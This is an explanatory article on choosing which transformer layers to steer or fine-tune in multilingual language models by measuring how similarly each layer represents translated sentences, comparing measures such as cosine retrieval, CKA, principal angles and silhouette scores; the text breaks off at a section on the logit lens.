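# Choosing which transformer layers to intervene on by measuring how similarly they represent different languages

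## What does it mean to intervene on a layer, and why does depth matter?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a series of similar blocks called layers. Researchers can read the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and they can also change them while the model runs. In a multilingual model, they can compare the numbers for a sentence and its translation to find the layer where the two are most alike. Some researchers use that comparison to decide at which layer to change the numbers.

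### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through the blocks, usually called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers. Because models have different numbers of layers, it helps to describe a layer by its relative depth, which is its number divided by the total. Layer 20 of 32 has a relative depth of about 0.63.

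Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state of a token after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what attention adds and m_ℓ is what the MLP adds. The equation leaves out some rescaling steps. The hidden state at any layer is therefore the token's original vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

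A hidden state belongs to one token, but comparing languages requires one vector per sentence, since a sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens. This vector can be the state of the last token, the only one that attends to the whole sentence, or the average of the states of all tokens. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that states at the last token of the prompt indicated more clearly which layers to change, while vectors averaged over the tokens of the response worked better for making the change. They therefore used the former for measuring and the latter for intervening.

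The comparison also needs parallel sentences (translations of the same sentence), so that a difference between two hidden states comes from the language and not the topic. The usual source is FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated sentences. For example, *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) used 260 English–Hindi pairs from FLORES to check an intervention's effect inside the model, and found that the distance between the average English state and the average Hindi state fell from 5.45 to 2.53. Distance is one of several measures of similarity, and they do not always agree.

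### Three forms of intervention

The simplest intervention adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v is a direction, and α sets how far to move the hidden state along it. To steer towards Spanish, most researchers compute v by averaging the hidden states of many Spanish texts at that layer and subtracting the average for another language. A variant uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that represents a hidden state as a few active features. The researcher changes the features, and the SAE converts them back into a hidden state.

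Another form takes something away:

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

The columns of U are a few perpendicular vectors of length one that span a subspace. Uᵀh measures how far the hidden state extends along each of these directions, and multiplying by U turns those measurements back into a vector, which the formula subtracts. With λ = 1 nothing is left along these directions, and with λ = 0.5 half is left. If hidden states differ along these directions mainly because the language differs, the subtraction should make the state less dependent on language. But in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), simple classifiers could still identify the language almost perfectly after the projection, so a good deal of language information must lie outside the estimated subspace.

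The remaining form changes the model itself:

θ′ = θ + M_ℓ ⊙ Δθ

θ stands for all the weights, Δθ for the changes that training makes, and M_ℓ is a mask that is 1 for the weights of layer ℓ and 0 everywhere else. In practice the mask often covers a few layers. The method in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) trains small additions to a selected window of layers. It also picks, separately, a layer at which training pulls the English and Arabic predictions together. That second choice follows a fixed rule: take the first layer at which the two languages' predictions differ by more than one standard deviation above the average over all layers. So a single method can involve two choices of depth, one for where to change the weights and one for where to compare the languages.

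*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares the trade-offs of different interventions. Adding vectors to the hidden state or suppressing parts of it takes little computation and is reversible, but the effect is moderate and side effects are common. Changing weights gives stronger and lasting control, but it takes much more computation and depends on picking the right part of the model.

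### What depth changes

Suppose a researcher adds αv after layer ℓ. The layers up to ℓ have already done their work on the current token and nothing about it changes. Every later layer computes from the altered state. Written out for the last layer, L:

h′_L = h_L + αv + (the changes in what layers ℓ+1 to L add)

The pushed vector itself stays in the sum to the end. What varies with depth is the term in brackets. After an early intervention there are many layers left, and they can amplify the push, turn it into something useful or cancel it. After an intervention at the last layer there are none, and v acts directly on the vocabulary scores. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) describes the same trade-off: too early, and later layers overwrite the change; too late, and it bypasses the computation that turns meaning into words. (The lower layers are untouched only within one pass. Once the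 model has produced a different token, that token enters at the bottom and goes through all of them.)

The best steering strength also depends on the layer. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues built *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering a model's output language, and tried steering vectors across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At early layers a strength of 1 was enough, and strong steering made the text incoherent. Around layer 20 the best strength was 5, and the text stayed readable. They suggest that later layers hold language information in a more modular way. It may also matter that the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so a vector of fixed size is a smaller share of a late state than of an early one. Whatever the cause, comparing layers at a single strength can mislead, because that strength may suit one layer much better than another.

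The best layer also varies from model to model. With the same kind of steering vector, *CLaS-Bench* selected layer 20 for Llama and layer 4 for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model of about the same size.

Intervening at several layers makes the choice even harder, because each intervention changes the hidden states that later layers receive. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) moves the hidden states of non-English claims towards their English counterparts, so that a model's true-or-false verdicts depend less on the claim's language. It picks the best single layer first, then adds layers one at a time, keeping the earlier corrections in place. Choosing three of 14 candidate layers in Mistral-7B this way takes 14 + 13 + 12 = 39 fits, while testing every combination would take 364.

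Sometimes, though, the choice of layer matters little. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) tested SAE-based steering at each layer of Google's 48-layer Gemma-3-12B. Steering at layer 6 gave the largest average gain on a multilingual reasoning test, 13.9 percentage points, but steering at the last layer gave 13.4. When an early layer and the last layer work about equally well, a rule for picking a single layer adds little.

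### The cost of trying every layer

The obvious way to find the best layer is a layer sweep: make the intervention at each layer and compare the results. For a model with 32 layers, five strengths and 20 languages, each with its own steering vector, this comes to

32 × 5 × 20 = 3,200 runs.

Each run produces many answers. *CLaS-Bench* has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, or 2,240 prompts for each target language. At that size, the sweep would produce about 7.2 million answers. A language classifier would have to check the language of each one, and a second model would have to judge its content. Robertson and colleagues call exhaustive search impractical for this reason, even with only two settings to tune, layer and strength.

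SAEs require additional compute because each layer needs its own. In *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), training one took about three hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so training them for all 32 layers of Llama would take roughly 96 hours. A well-equipped group can manage that, but has to repeat the training for each new model. Researchers who rely on published SAEs are limited to the layers those cover, which for the *CLaS-Bench* experiments on Llama meant five out of 32.

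Measuring similarity takes far less compute. FLORES-200 has about 1,000 test sentences per language, so 20 languages need about 20,000 passes through the model. Each pass yields the hidden states at all 32 layers, and the model does not have to generate any text.

Work on other kinds of steering gives some reason to think that measurements that take little compute can replace part of a sweep. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards or away from behaviours such as flattery. Their full sweep covered 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour. They then ranked the layers by how cleanly examples with and without the behaviour separated along the steering vector, which they could compute from hidden states they already had. Trying only the three top-ranked layers took 15 runs and, on multiple-choice questions, recovered a median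 of 97% of the full sweep's improvement. The top layer alone recovered 83%. Robertson and colleagues ranked layers by a related measure, limited an automated search to the top 15, and needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to get within 5% of the best result found.

Both results concern behaviours rather than languages, and in both the researchers measured the property they wanted to steer. Similarity between languages is a less direct guide when the aim is, say, to make a model refuse dangerous requests. But it seems likely that here too a measurement can narrow down the layers worth trying without identifying the best one.

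### The idea, and three aims it might serve

The idea is to run parallel sentences through the model, find the layer that represents the languages most similarly, and intervene there.

The reasoning behind it is that if a question in Swahili and the same question in English arrive at nearly the same hidden state, whatever acts on one should act on the other. Many studies place that layer somewhere in the middle of the stack. But other rules exist. The method in *MPR-GUI* (2025), a study of models that operate graphical interfaces, intervenes where the languages differ most, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* looks for layers where similarity and difference are in balance. Often there is no measurement at all. The experiments in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because earlier work had pointed to intermediate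 layers, and only afterwards compared it with four others. (It came out best overall.)

Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that researchers want different things.

**Some interventions aim for a change that holds in every language**, and safety training is the standard case. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chose the layer at which hidden states cluster most by meaning relative to language, trained a small classifier there to recognise harmful requests, and then trained the model to use the classifier's output. The safety data were only in English, Chinese and Korean, but harmful requests in Swahili succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in just 13% of cases on one test set, compared with 44 to 57% after six standard kinds of safety training. Choosing layers by cross-language similarity suits this aim best, although in *LASA* the chosen layer is where the classifier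 reads the hidden state, and the later weight updates are not confined to that layer.

One aim of intervening is to change the output language, so that the model answers in German, for example, whatever the language of the question. *CLaS-Bench* scores this by the harmonic mean of language fidelity (the share of answers in the requested language) and the relevance of the answers. A model that always answers in German but is relevant only 10% of the time therefore scores 18%. On arithmetic alone, the layer where the languages are most similar looks like a poor choice for this aim, because the steering vector is the difference between two languages' average states, which is smaller when those states are closer. In practice, the difference never vanishes. In Llama, simple classifiers identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

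An intervention can try to improve a model's answers in its weaker languages. For example, a model may solve a maths problem in English but fail on its Bengali translation. Pushing the Bengali question's hidden state towards the English one, or projecting language out of it, may let the question benefit from whatever the model does well in English. The intervention needs a layer where the model can use the same computation for both languages, but it must also leave the model with what it needs to reply in Bengali. These requirements may well conflict. *Beyond Accuracy* compared several such interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, and the one that raised accuracy most on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, also lowered language fidelity. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone could therefore mean choosing the one that is best at making the model answer in English.

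## How is the similarity of languages at a layer measured?

All the measures start from parallel sentences and represent each sentence as one vector at each layer. For n sentences in two languages, each layer yields two tables, X and Y, with a row for each sentence and a column for each of the d dimensions of the hidden state (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Row i of X and row i of Y represent sentences with the same meaning. Each measure reduces the two tables to one number per layer, and these numbers form a curve across the layers.

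The definition of similarity varies so much between measures that two languages can get the maximum score on one and zero on another at the same layer. Some of these disagreements are directly relevant to whether an intervention would work.

### Cosine similarity and translation retrieval

The simplest measure compares each sentence with its own translation:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. The layer's score is the average cosine over the n pairs.

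Unrelated sentences often have high cosines too. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) introduce a method for estimating how well mainly English models handle other languages. They computed the average cosine between English and each of more than a hundred languages, once for translations and once for unrelated sentences. Across languages, the two averages correlated at 0.92 in Google's Gemma-7B and 0.91 in the first Llama-7B, so languages with high averages for translations tended to have high averages for unrelated sentences too.

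Their solution is to count how often the translation is the best match:

MEXA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ cᵢᵢ > every cᵢⱼ and cⱼᵢ with j ≠ i ]

Here cᵢⱼ is the cosine between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A sentence counts only if it and its translation are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the other language. In a table of random numbers, cᵢᵢ is the largest of the 2n − 1 entries in its row and column with probability 1/(2n − 1), or 0.5% for 100 sentences. The probability of scoring 5% or more by chance is then about 0.00016, so 100 sentences are enough for most purposes.

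The retrieval score also predicts performance better than the plain cosine does. In Gemma-7B, it correlated at 0.93 with accuracy on Belebele, a reading test in over a hundred languages, compared with 0.77 for the cosine. These correlations compare languages, with the layers merged into one score, so they don't show that the layer with the highest score is the best one to change. If the model finds every translation at ten layers in a row, those layers all get the maximum score and can't be ranked. Each extra sentence also adds a possible wrong match, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of sentences.

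A layer can get a high retrieval score even if all the Hindi sentences are far from all the English ones, as long as each sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence in the other language. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a stricter test for individual exam questions. A question and answer option must be closer to their translation than to a different option in the other language. The translations must also be closer to each other than two different options in the same language are. This second condition is much harder to meet because two Hindi texts share at least their language.

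### Comparing arrangements: CCA and CKA

Another approach is to compare how the sentences in each language are arranged relative to one another, regardless of where they are. For example, if the English sentence about rain is close to the one about snow and far from the one about taxes, we can check whether the same is true of the Hindi sentences.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the older method, looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the n sentences. It then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because the weights can take any value, stretching the hidden states in any direction leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure unaffected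 by such stretching gives every representation the same score when there are at least as many dimensions as examples. With 4,096 dimensions and about 1,000 FLORES sentences, CCA would find perfect correlation at every layer, even with the translations in the wrong order. Some researchers avoid this problem by first reducing the tables to their main directions, but the score then depends on how many directions they keep.

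Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. The usual, linear version takes three steps. First, subtract from each column its average, separately in X and Y. Next, compute the dot product of every pair of sentences within each language:

K = XXᵀ,  L = YYᵀ

These are n × n tables, and Kᵢⱼ is large if sentences i and j lie in similar directions from the average sentence. Finally, compare the two tables entry by entry:

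CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

This is the cosine between K and L if we treat each table as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. The formula never compares an English vector with a Hindi one. Its value stays the same if we shift all the Hindi vectors by the same amount, rotate them together or multiply them by a constant.

CKA does not change when one set of representations is rotated, which suited its original purpose. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare separately trained networks, where dimension 17 of one network has no relation to dimension 17 of the other, and CKA correctly matched their layers where CCA failed. But two languages in one model share the same dimensions, and the later layers apply the same weights to both. If the Hindi representations are a rotated copy of the English ones, the later layers receive quite different inputs for the two languages,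 even though CKA is still 1.

CKA is nevertheless a common choice for picking layers. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from a model in every language at once. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, they averaged CKA over all pairs of languages at each layer and combined the average with a second measure, LRDS.

### Two kinds of subspace

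Papers on this topic use the word "subspace" in two senses, which are easy to confuse.

One way to compare two languages at a layer is by the directions along which sentences differ within each language. To estimate these for English, a researcher subtracts the mean row from X, the matrix of English sentence representations, and finds the k perpendicular directions along which its rows vary most. These directions become the columns of a matrix Uₐ, and the same procedure on Y, the matrix for the other language, gives U_b. The singular values of UₐᵀU_b are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The angles are all 0° when the two subspaces are the same and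 all 90° when they are perpendicular.

The angle between two random k-dimensional subspaces is close to 90° when k is much smaller than the dimension d of the full space. The squared length of a random unit vector is spread evenly over the d dimensions on average, so a share k/d falls within any given k-dimensional subspace. The mean squared cosine between two random subspaces is therefore k/d. With k = 10 and d = 4,096, this is 0.0024, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.05 and an angle of about 87°.

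Researchers summarise the angles in different ways. In a study of how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months and hours, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) averaged the cosines and compared the result with that for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) used the median angle at each layer to compare separately fine-tuned translation models. The models used largely the same neurons, but their main directions diverged in the upper layers, so shared neurons are weak evidence for shared directions.

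The other sense is the set of directions along which the languages differ. This is the U subtracted by an intervention meant to remove language from a hidden state. *Beyond Accuracy* estimates it in two ways. The first takes the average hidden state of each language and finds the directions that separate the averages, which for eleven languages can be at most ten. The second subtracts from each translation's hidden state the average over all translations of the same problem, rescales what is left, and finds the main directions of these remainders. The second method can yield more than ten directions, and it favours those along which translations differ repeatedly.

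The angles between two languages' meaning directions can be small even when a language direction separates the two languages. This happens, for example, if Hindi sentences vary along the same directions as English ones but around a different average, and it seems to be the normal situation. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained linear classifiers on six models and identified the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the embeddings, so apparently none of these layers is free of language directions. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports both the number of dimensions that each language occupies at a layer, which is well below the size of the hidden state, and the cosine between the languages' average vectors.

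### Grouping by meaning or by language

If a researcher pools the hidden states of all languages, do they cluster by meaning or by language? The silhouette score answers this for any grouping. For each vector, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A vector's silhouette score is close to 1 if the vector is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative if another group is closer. Yang and colleagues compute the average score twice at each layer, first grouping all translations of a query together and then grouping all queries in a language together. They use the gap between the two averages to choose a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average for grouping by query rises and then falls with depth, while the average for grouping by language falls and then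 rises.

The two scores are not quite comparable, because the score for meaning tends to fall as the test set grows. Grouping by meaning produces one small group per query, so adding queries makes it more likely that some other group lies nearby, while the number of language groups stays the same.

The linguistic regions development score (LRDS) also measures clustering by language, and it uses only sentences with different meanings:

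LRDS = average cosine within a language − average cosine across languages

A high LRDS means that the layer represents two unrelated sentences more similarly when they are in the same language. Li and colleagues regard a layer as language-agnostic when its LRDS is near zero. The formula doesn't use translations, so LRDS can detect that the representations of different languages have moved apart, but not whether sentences lie near their translations.

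### Four sentences in two languages

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Take a model with five dimensions and four English sentences whose hidden states form a square:

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0, 0, 0)

The Hindi translations come in three versions. In the "identical" version, they have the same vectors as the English sentences. In the "offset" version, each has the same vector as its English sentence plus 3 in the fifth dimension, so the first sentence becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 3). In the "orthogonal" version, the Hindi vectors form the same square in the third and fourth dimensions, so the first sentence becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

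In the offset version, the vectors for a sentence and its translation have a dot product of 1 and lengths of 1 and √10, so their cosine is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. In the orthogonal version, every dot product across languages is 0, so the cosine is also 0.

For CKA, the English table K has 1 on the diagonal, −1 for opposite corners of the square and 0 elsewhere. Its squared entries add up to 8. The Hindi table L equals K in all three versions, because centring removes the offset and a square has the same dot products in any pair of dimensions. So CKA = 8 / (√8 · √8) = 1 each time.

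For the principal angles, each language varies along two dimensions. English varies along the first two in every version. Hindi varies along the same two in the identical and offset versions, and along the third and fourth in the orthogonal version.

| Measure | Identical | Offset | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, translations | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Average cosine, unrelated sentences across languages | −0.33 | −0.11 | 0 |
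| Retrieval score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Principal angles | 0°, 0° | 0°, 0° | 90°, 90° |
| Silhouette by meaning | 1 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Silhouette by language | −0.25 | 0.51 | −0.12 |
| LRDS | 0 | 0.37 | −0.33 |

Suppose the first sentence is a polite request and the third a rude one. The English steering vector from rude to polite is the difference between them, (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). In the identical and offset versions, the polite and rude Hindi sentences differ by the same vector, so adding it to the rude one gives the polite one. In the orthogonal version, the Hindi difference is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). Adding the English vector to the rude Hindi sentence gives (2, 0, −1, 0, 0), which is as rude as before along the direction that separates polite from rude in Hindi. CKA is still 1 in this version, so a high CKA does not imply that a steering vector from one language will work in another.

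LRDS doesn't help here because it is negative in the orthogonal version, and a negative score counts as language-agnostic. A layer like this would therefore score well on both CKA and LRDS. The offset version produces the opposite error: the silhouette scores and LRDS all indicate that the states cluster by language, even though the steering vector transfers perfectly.

Principal angles detect the orthogonal version, but they can miss other differences because they don't depend on which sentence translates which. Rotating the Hindi square by 90° within the first two dimensions moves each Hindi sentence to the position of the next English one. Both angles are still 0° and CKA is still 1, but the cosine between translations is 0, the retrieval score is 0, and the English vector for politeness now changes something else in Hindi.

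In this example, the cosine between translations, taken after subtracting each language's average from its vectors, matches whether the steering vector works across languages in every case. It is 1 for the identical and offset cases and 0 for the orthogonal and quarter-turn cases. The match may be less exact in real models, because their later layers are not linear and a large offset might change how they respond to the same steering vector.

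*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a cosine computed after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. In the orthogonal version, this cosine would be 1. The same rotation would turn the English steering vector into a working Hindi one, but the researcher would need parallel sentences to estimate the rotation, and would in effect be building a separate vector for Hindi.

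The two estimates of the language subspace also differ. In the orthogonal version, the average English and Hindi vectors are both zero, so comparing averages finds no language direction, while the problem-by-problem method finds two.

### Dominant directions

The hidden states of real models occupy a narrow cone rather than spreading evenly around zero, a property known as anisotropy. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured it in 21 models from five families. At the layers where languages shared most, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states was between 0.86 and 0.99.

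In the orthogonal version of the toy example, adding 5 in the fifth dimension to every vector in both languages raises the cosine between translations from 0 to 25/26, or 0.96. The cosine between unrelated English and Hindi sentences rises by the same amount, even though the relation between the languages hasn't changed. The same compression affects LRDS, which is a difference between two such cosines. In Li and colleagues' experiments, its lowest value in Llama-3.1-8B was just 0.0039, so comparing raw values between models makes little sense.

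Subtracting the average vector removes a shared shift like this one, but a few directions can still account for most of the variance. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two directions out of as many as 5,120 accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer of greatest sharing. Classifiers that Holmström and colleagues trained to identify the language performed at chance using those two directions alone, but were 96 to 99% accurate using all the others. A method that begins by keeping only the highest-variance directions can therefore discard the language information and make the languages appear to have merged. It can also miss real sharing. One such method gave the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B a score of 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B, although XGLM was much better at transferring a skill from English to other languages.

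A few high-variance directions can dominate principal angles when k, the number of directions kept, is small. They can also dominate CKA, even though it keeps every direction, because a direction with ten times the variance contributes a hundred times as much to the sums in the formula. Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's insensitivity to the direction that all hidden states share. That can't be the whole explanation, because centring removes a constant shift. The large contribution of the few high-variance directions seems the more likely cause.

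### Too few sentences

CKA is also biased upwards when there are fewer sentences than dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random, unrelated data. When both tables have d columns it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

With d = 4,096 and 1,000 sentences, pure noise scores 0.80. Li and colleagues used 203 chemistry questions per language, and with that few the formula gives pure noise a score of 0.95.

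The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a sentence with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals agree whatever the sentences mean. In the square example, suppose the four Hindi sentences are matched to the English ones at random. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 rotate or mirror the square and give a CKA of 1, and the other 16 give 0.5. The average CKA is 0.67, even though the pairing contains no information.

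The correction sets both diagonals to zero and centres what remains in a slightly different way:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n−2) − rⱼ/(n−2) + t/((n−1)(n−2)) for i ≠ j

Here rᵢ is the sum of row i, t is the sum of the whole table, and the diagonal of K̃ is zero. Using K̃ and L̃ in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. In the example, the 8 orders that preserve the square still score 1 and the other 16 now score −0.5, so the average is 0.

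There is good evidence that the correction matters in practice. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 of the same images. Ordinary CKA was almost as high when they shuffled the scans as when they matched them correctly, while debiased CKA fell to zero for the shuffled scans. For language models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise or breaking the pairing raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. However, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual debiased estimator can come out far too low when the data cover only a sample of the dimensions as well as of the inputs. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but researchers who read out a model's full hidden state should avoid it.

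The bias is probably smaller for hidden states than the formula suggests, because they vary mainly along a few directions and so behave as if d were much lower. In the work by Li and colleagues, the average CKA over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.65, well below the 0.95 for noise. Finding out how much of the 0.65 reflects real similarity rather than bias would require a shuffled comparison.

This bias can change the ranking of layers because it varies with depth. Although n and d are the same at every layer, the bias also depends on how evenly the variance of the hidden states is spread across directions, which changes from layer to layer. Part of a peak in the curve could therefore come from that spread rather than from how similarly the layer represents the languages.

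### Pooling, translation and tokenization

A plain average gives the first tokens of a sentence as much weight as the last, although the first tokens carry little of the sentence's context. Kargaran and colleagues therefore weighted token t of a sentence with T tokens by t/(1 + 2 + … + T), and compared this with taking only the last token. On FLORES, the retrieval score averaged over the layers correlated with task performance at 0.93 with both methods. On Bible verses, the correlation was 0.88 with the weighted average and 0.77 with the last token.

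They attribute this to memorisation. In one open training corpus, 92 times as many documents contained the exact Bible sentences as the FLORES ones. When a model has memorised a verse, the last token's state may mostly encode the verse's next word. Studies also mix pooling methods. Li and colleagues computed CKA from last tokens and LRDS from averages over tokens, so the two curves they combined describe different vectors.

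Translation quality matters because a measure can't distinguish a bad translation from a bad representation. The Bible texts use outdated spelling in some languages, the Arabic has vowel marks that modern writing leaves out, and verses don't always match one to one. The average retrieval score of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.40 on FLORES but 0.21 on the Bible. (The two sets also cover somewhat different languages, so the texts may not account for the whole gap.)

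Tokenization also shifts the curve. Arabic in Latin letters aligned less well with English than Arabic in its own script, although among languages with very little training data, those in Latin script tended to align better. Languages that share tokens also look more similar. All the measures Holmström and colleagues compared correlated with vocabulary overlap, at roughly 0.33 to 0.41. A name or number that is the same token in both languages enters the first layer with the same vector, so the effect should be strongest in the earliest layers. Languages that need more tokens for the same sentence can also distort token-level measures, so the researchers drew 10,000 tokens from each language for these measures.

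### Baselines and checks

A similarity score needs a baseline, which is the score expected if the two languages' representations were unrelated. For cosine similarity, the baseline is the average over pairs of unrelated sentences from the same two languages at the same layer. For CKA, it is the score on the same data with the translations in random order. Debiased CKA also needs this baseline, because real sentences have structure that random numbers lack. For retrieval, the baseline is the chance level of 1/(2n − 1).

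Principal angles between two languages' subspaces are best compared with two baselines. The lower one comes from random subspaces, whose mean squared cosine is k/d for k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Languages easily exceed it, because all hidden states at a layer tend to share the same dominant directions whatever the text. An estimate of the best attainable value would also help, for example from comparing two halves of the English sentences. If the two halves are 20° apart, then 25° between English and Hindi is close to the best attainable.

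*Beyond Accuracy* compares the directions that separate languages with a random subspace and with the directions of highest variance regardless of language. The second comparison is more demanding, because if removing the high-variance directions has the same effect as removing the supposed language directions, the effect may have nothing to do with language.

Passing these checks doesn't make a measure useful. To find out which measures predict performance in other languages, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned the 21 models on English examples of five tasks and tested them in up to nine other languages. The best predictor was interlingual local overlap, which is how often each token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.90, and it was the only one of four measures whose link with performance also held within model families. A measure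 that correlates two languages' representations dimension by dimension reached 0.84. CKA reached 0.14, and its scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all models, including the mostly English ones.

That is a poor result for CKA, but the experiment compared whole models rather than the layers within one. A measure could vary informatively across layers even if it is nearly constant between models. Ranking models well also doesn't guarantee that a measure will peak at the right layer.

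## Do languages align best in the middle layers, and why?

In most models that researchers have measured, the hidden states for a sentence and its translation are most similar somewhere in the middle layers. But the middle covers many layers, and one common way of comparing languages shows no peak there. Knowing what causes the peak helps with both problems, because the causes suggest what might move it and what the hidden states at the peak still contain.

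### Where the peak lies

Yang and colleagues located the peak in seven models, using the gap between their silhouette scores for meaning and for language.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer with the largest gap | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
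| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |

Model size doesn't predict where alignment peaks. The models at the top and bottom of the table are about the same size, and within families, the peak moves later as Qwen3 models get larger but earlier as Qwen2.5 models get larger. Two of the Qwen2.5 models peak at layer 29, although one has 48 layers and the other 64, so for that pair the layer number is a better guide than relative depth.

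Across the seven models, alignment peaks at an average of 58% of the way through the layers. Applying that average to each model would select layer 37 in Qwen2.5-32B, eight layers after the measured peak, and layer 19 in Llama, five layers after it. Whether these errors matter depends on how flat each model's alignment curve is near its peak, which can't be determined from the peak's position alone.

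The layer where alignment peaks doesn't seem to depend on which system translated the sentences. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with translations from GPT-4o, Google Translate and NLLB (a translation model from Meta), and found no meaningful difference in where the peak lay.

### Why the two ends differ between languages

The simplest explanation for alignment peaking in the middle layers is that hidden states near the first and last layers have to be close to tokens, and most tokens belong to particular languages.

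At the input, a token's hidden state is the vector that the model looks up for that token. The English "flower" and the Chinese "花" have separate entries in the vocabulary, and the surrounding sentence has not yet affected their vectors. At the output, the model computes each token's score as the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for that token. To produce "花" rather than "flower", the final state must have a larger dot product with the vector for "花". Two prompts with the same meaning but different correct next tokens therefore need different final states, even if their hidden states were similar in earlier layers.

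The middle layers have no such requirement. Sharing representations across languages probably has some benefit, because the model can then store a fact or procedure once and use it in every language.

The early layers also have to combine word fragments into words. If the tokenizer splits a word into three fragments, the state of the last fragment can't represent the word's meaning until attention has brought in information from the other two. When a language's words are split into more fragments, the model has more to combine, so it may need more layers before its representations of sentences in that language resemble those of their translations.

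This explains why alignment is low in the first and last layers, but not what the middle layers represent. The shared representation could be English, with the model in effect translating the input into English and then translating back. It could also consist of concepts that don't belong to any language.

### Reading hidden states as words

Much of the early evidence for English came from a technique called the logit lens. Normally a model converts only the last layer's hidden state into scores for the next token. Hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's state and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

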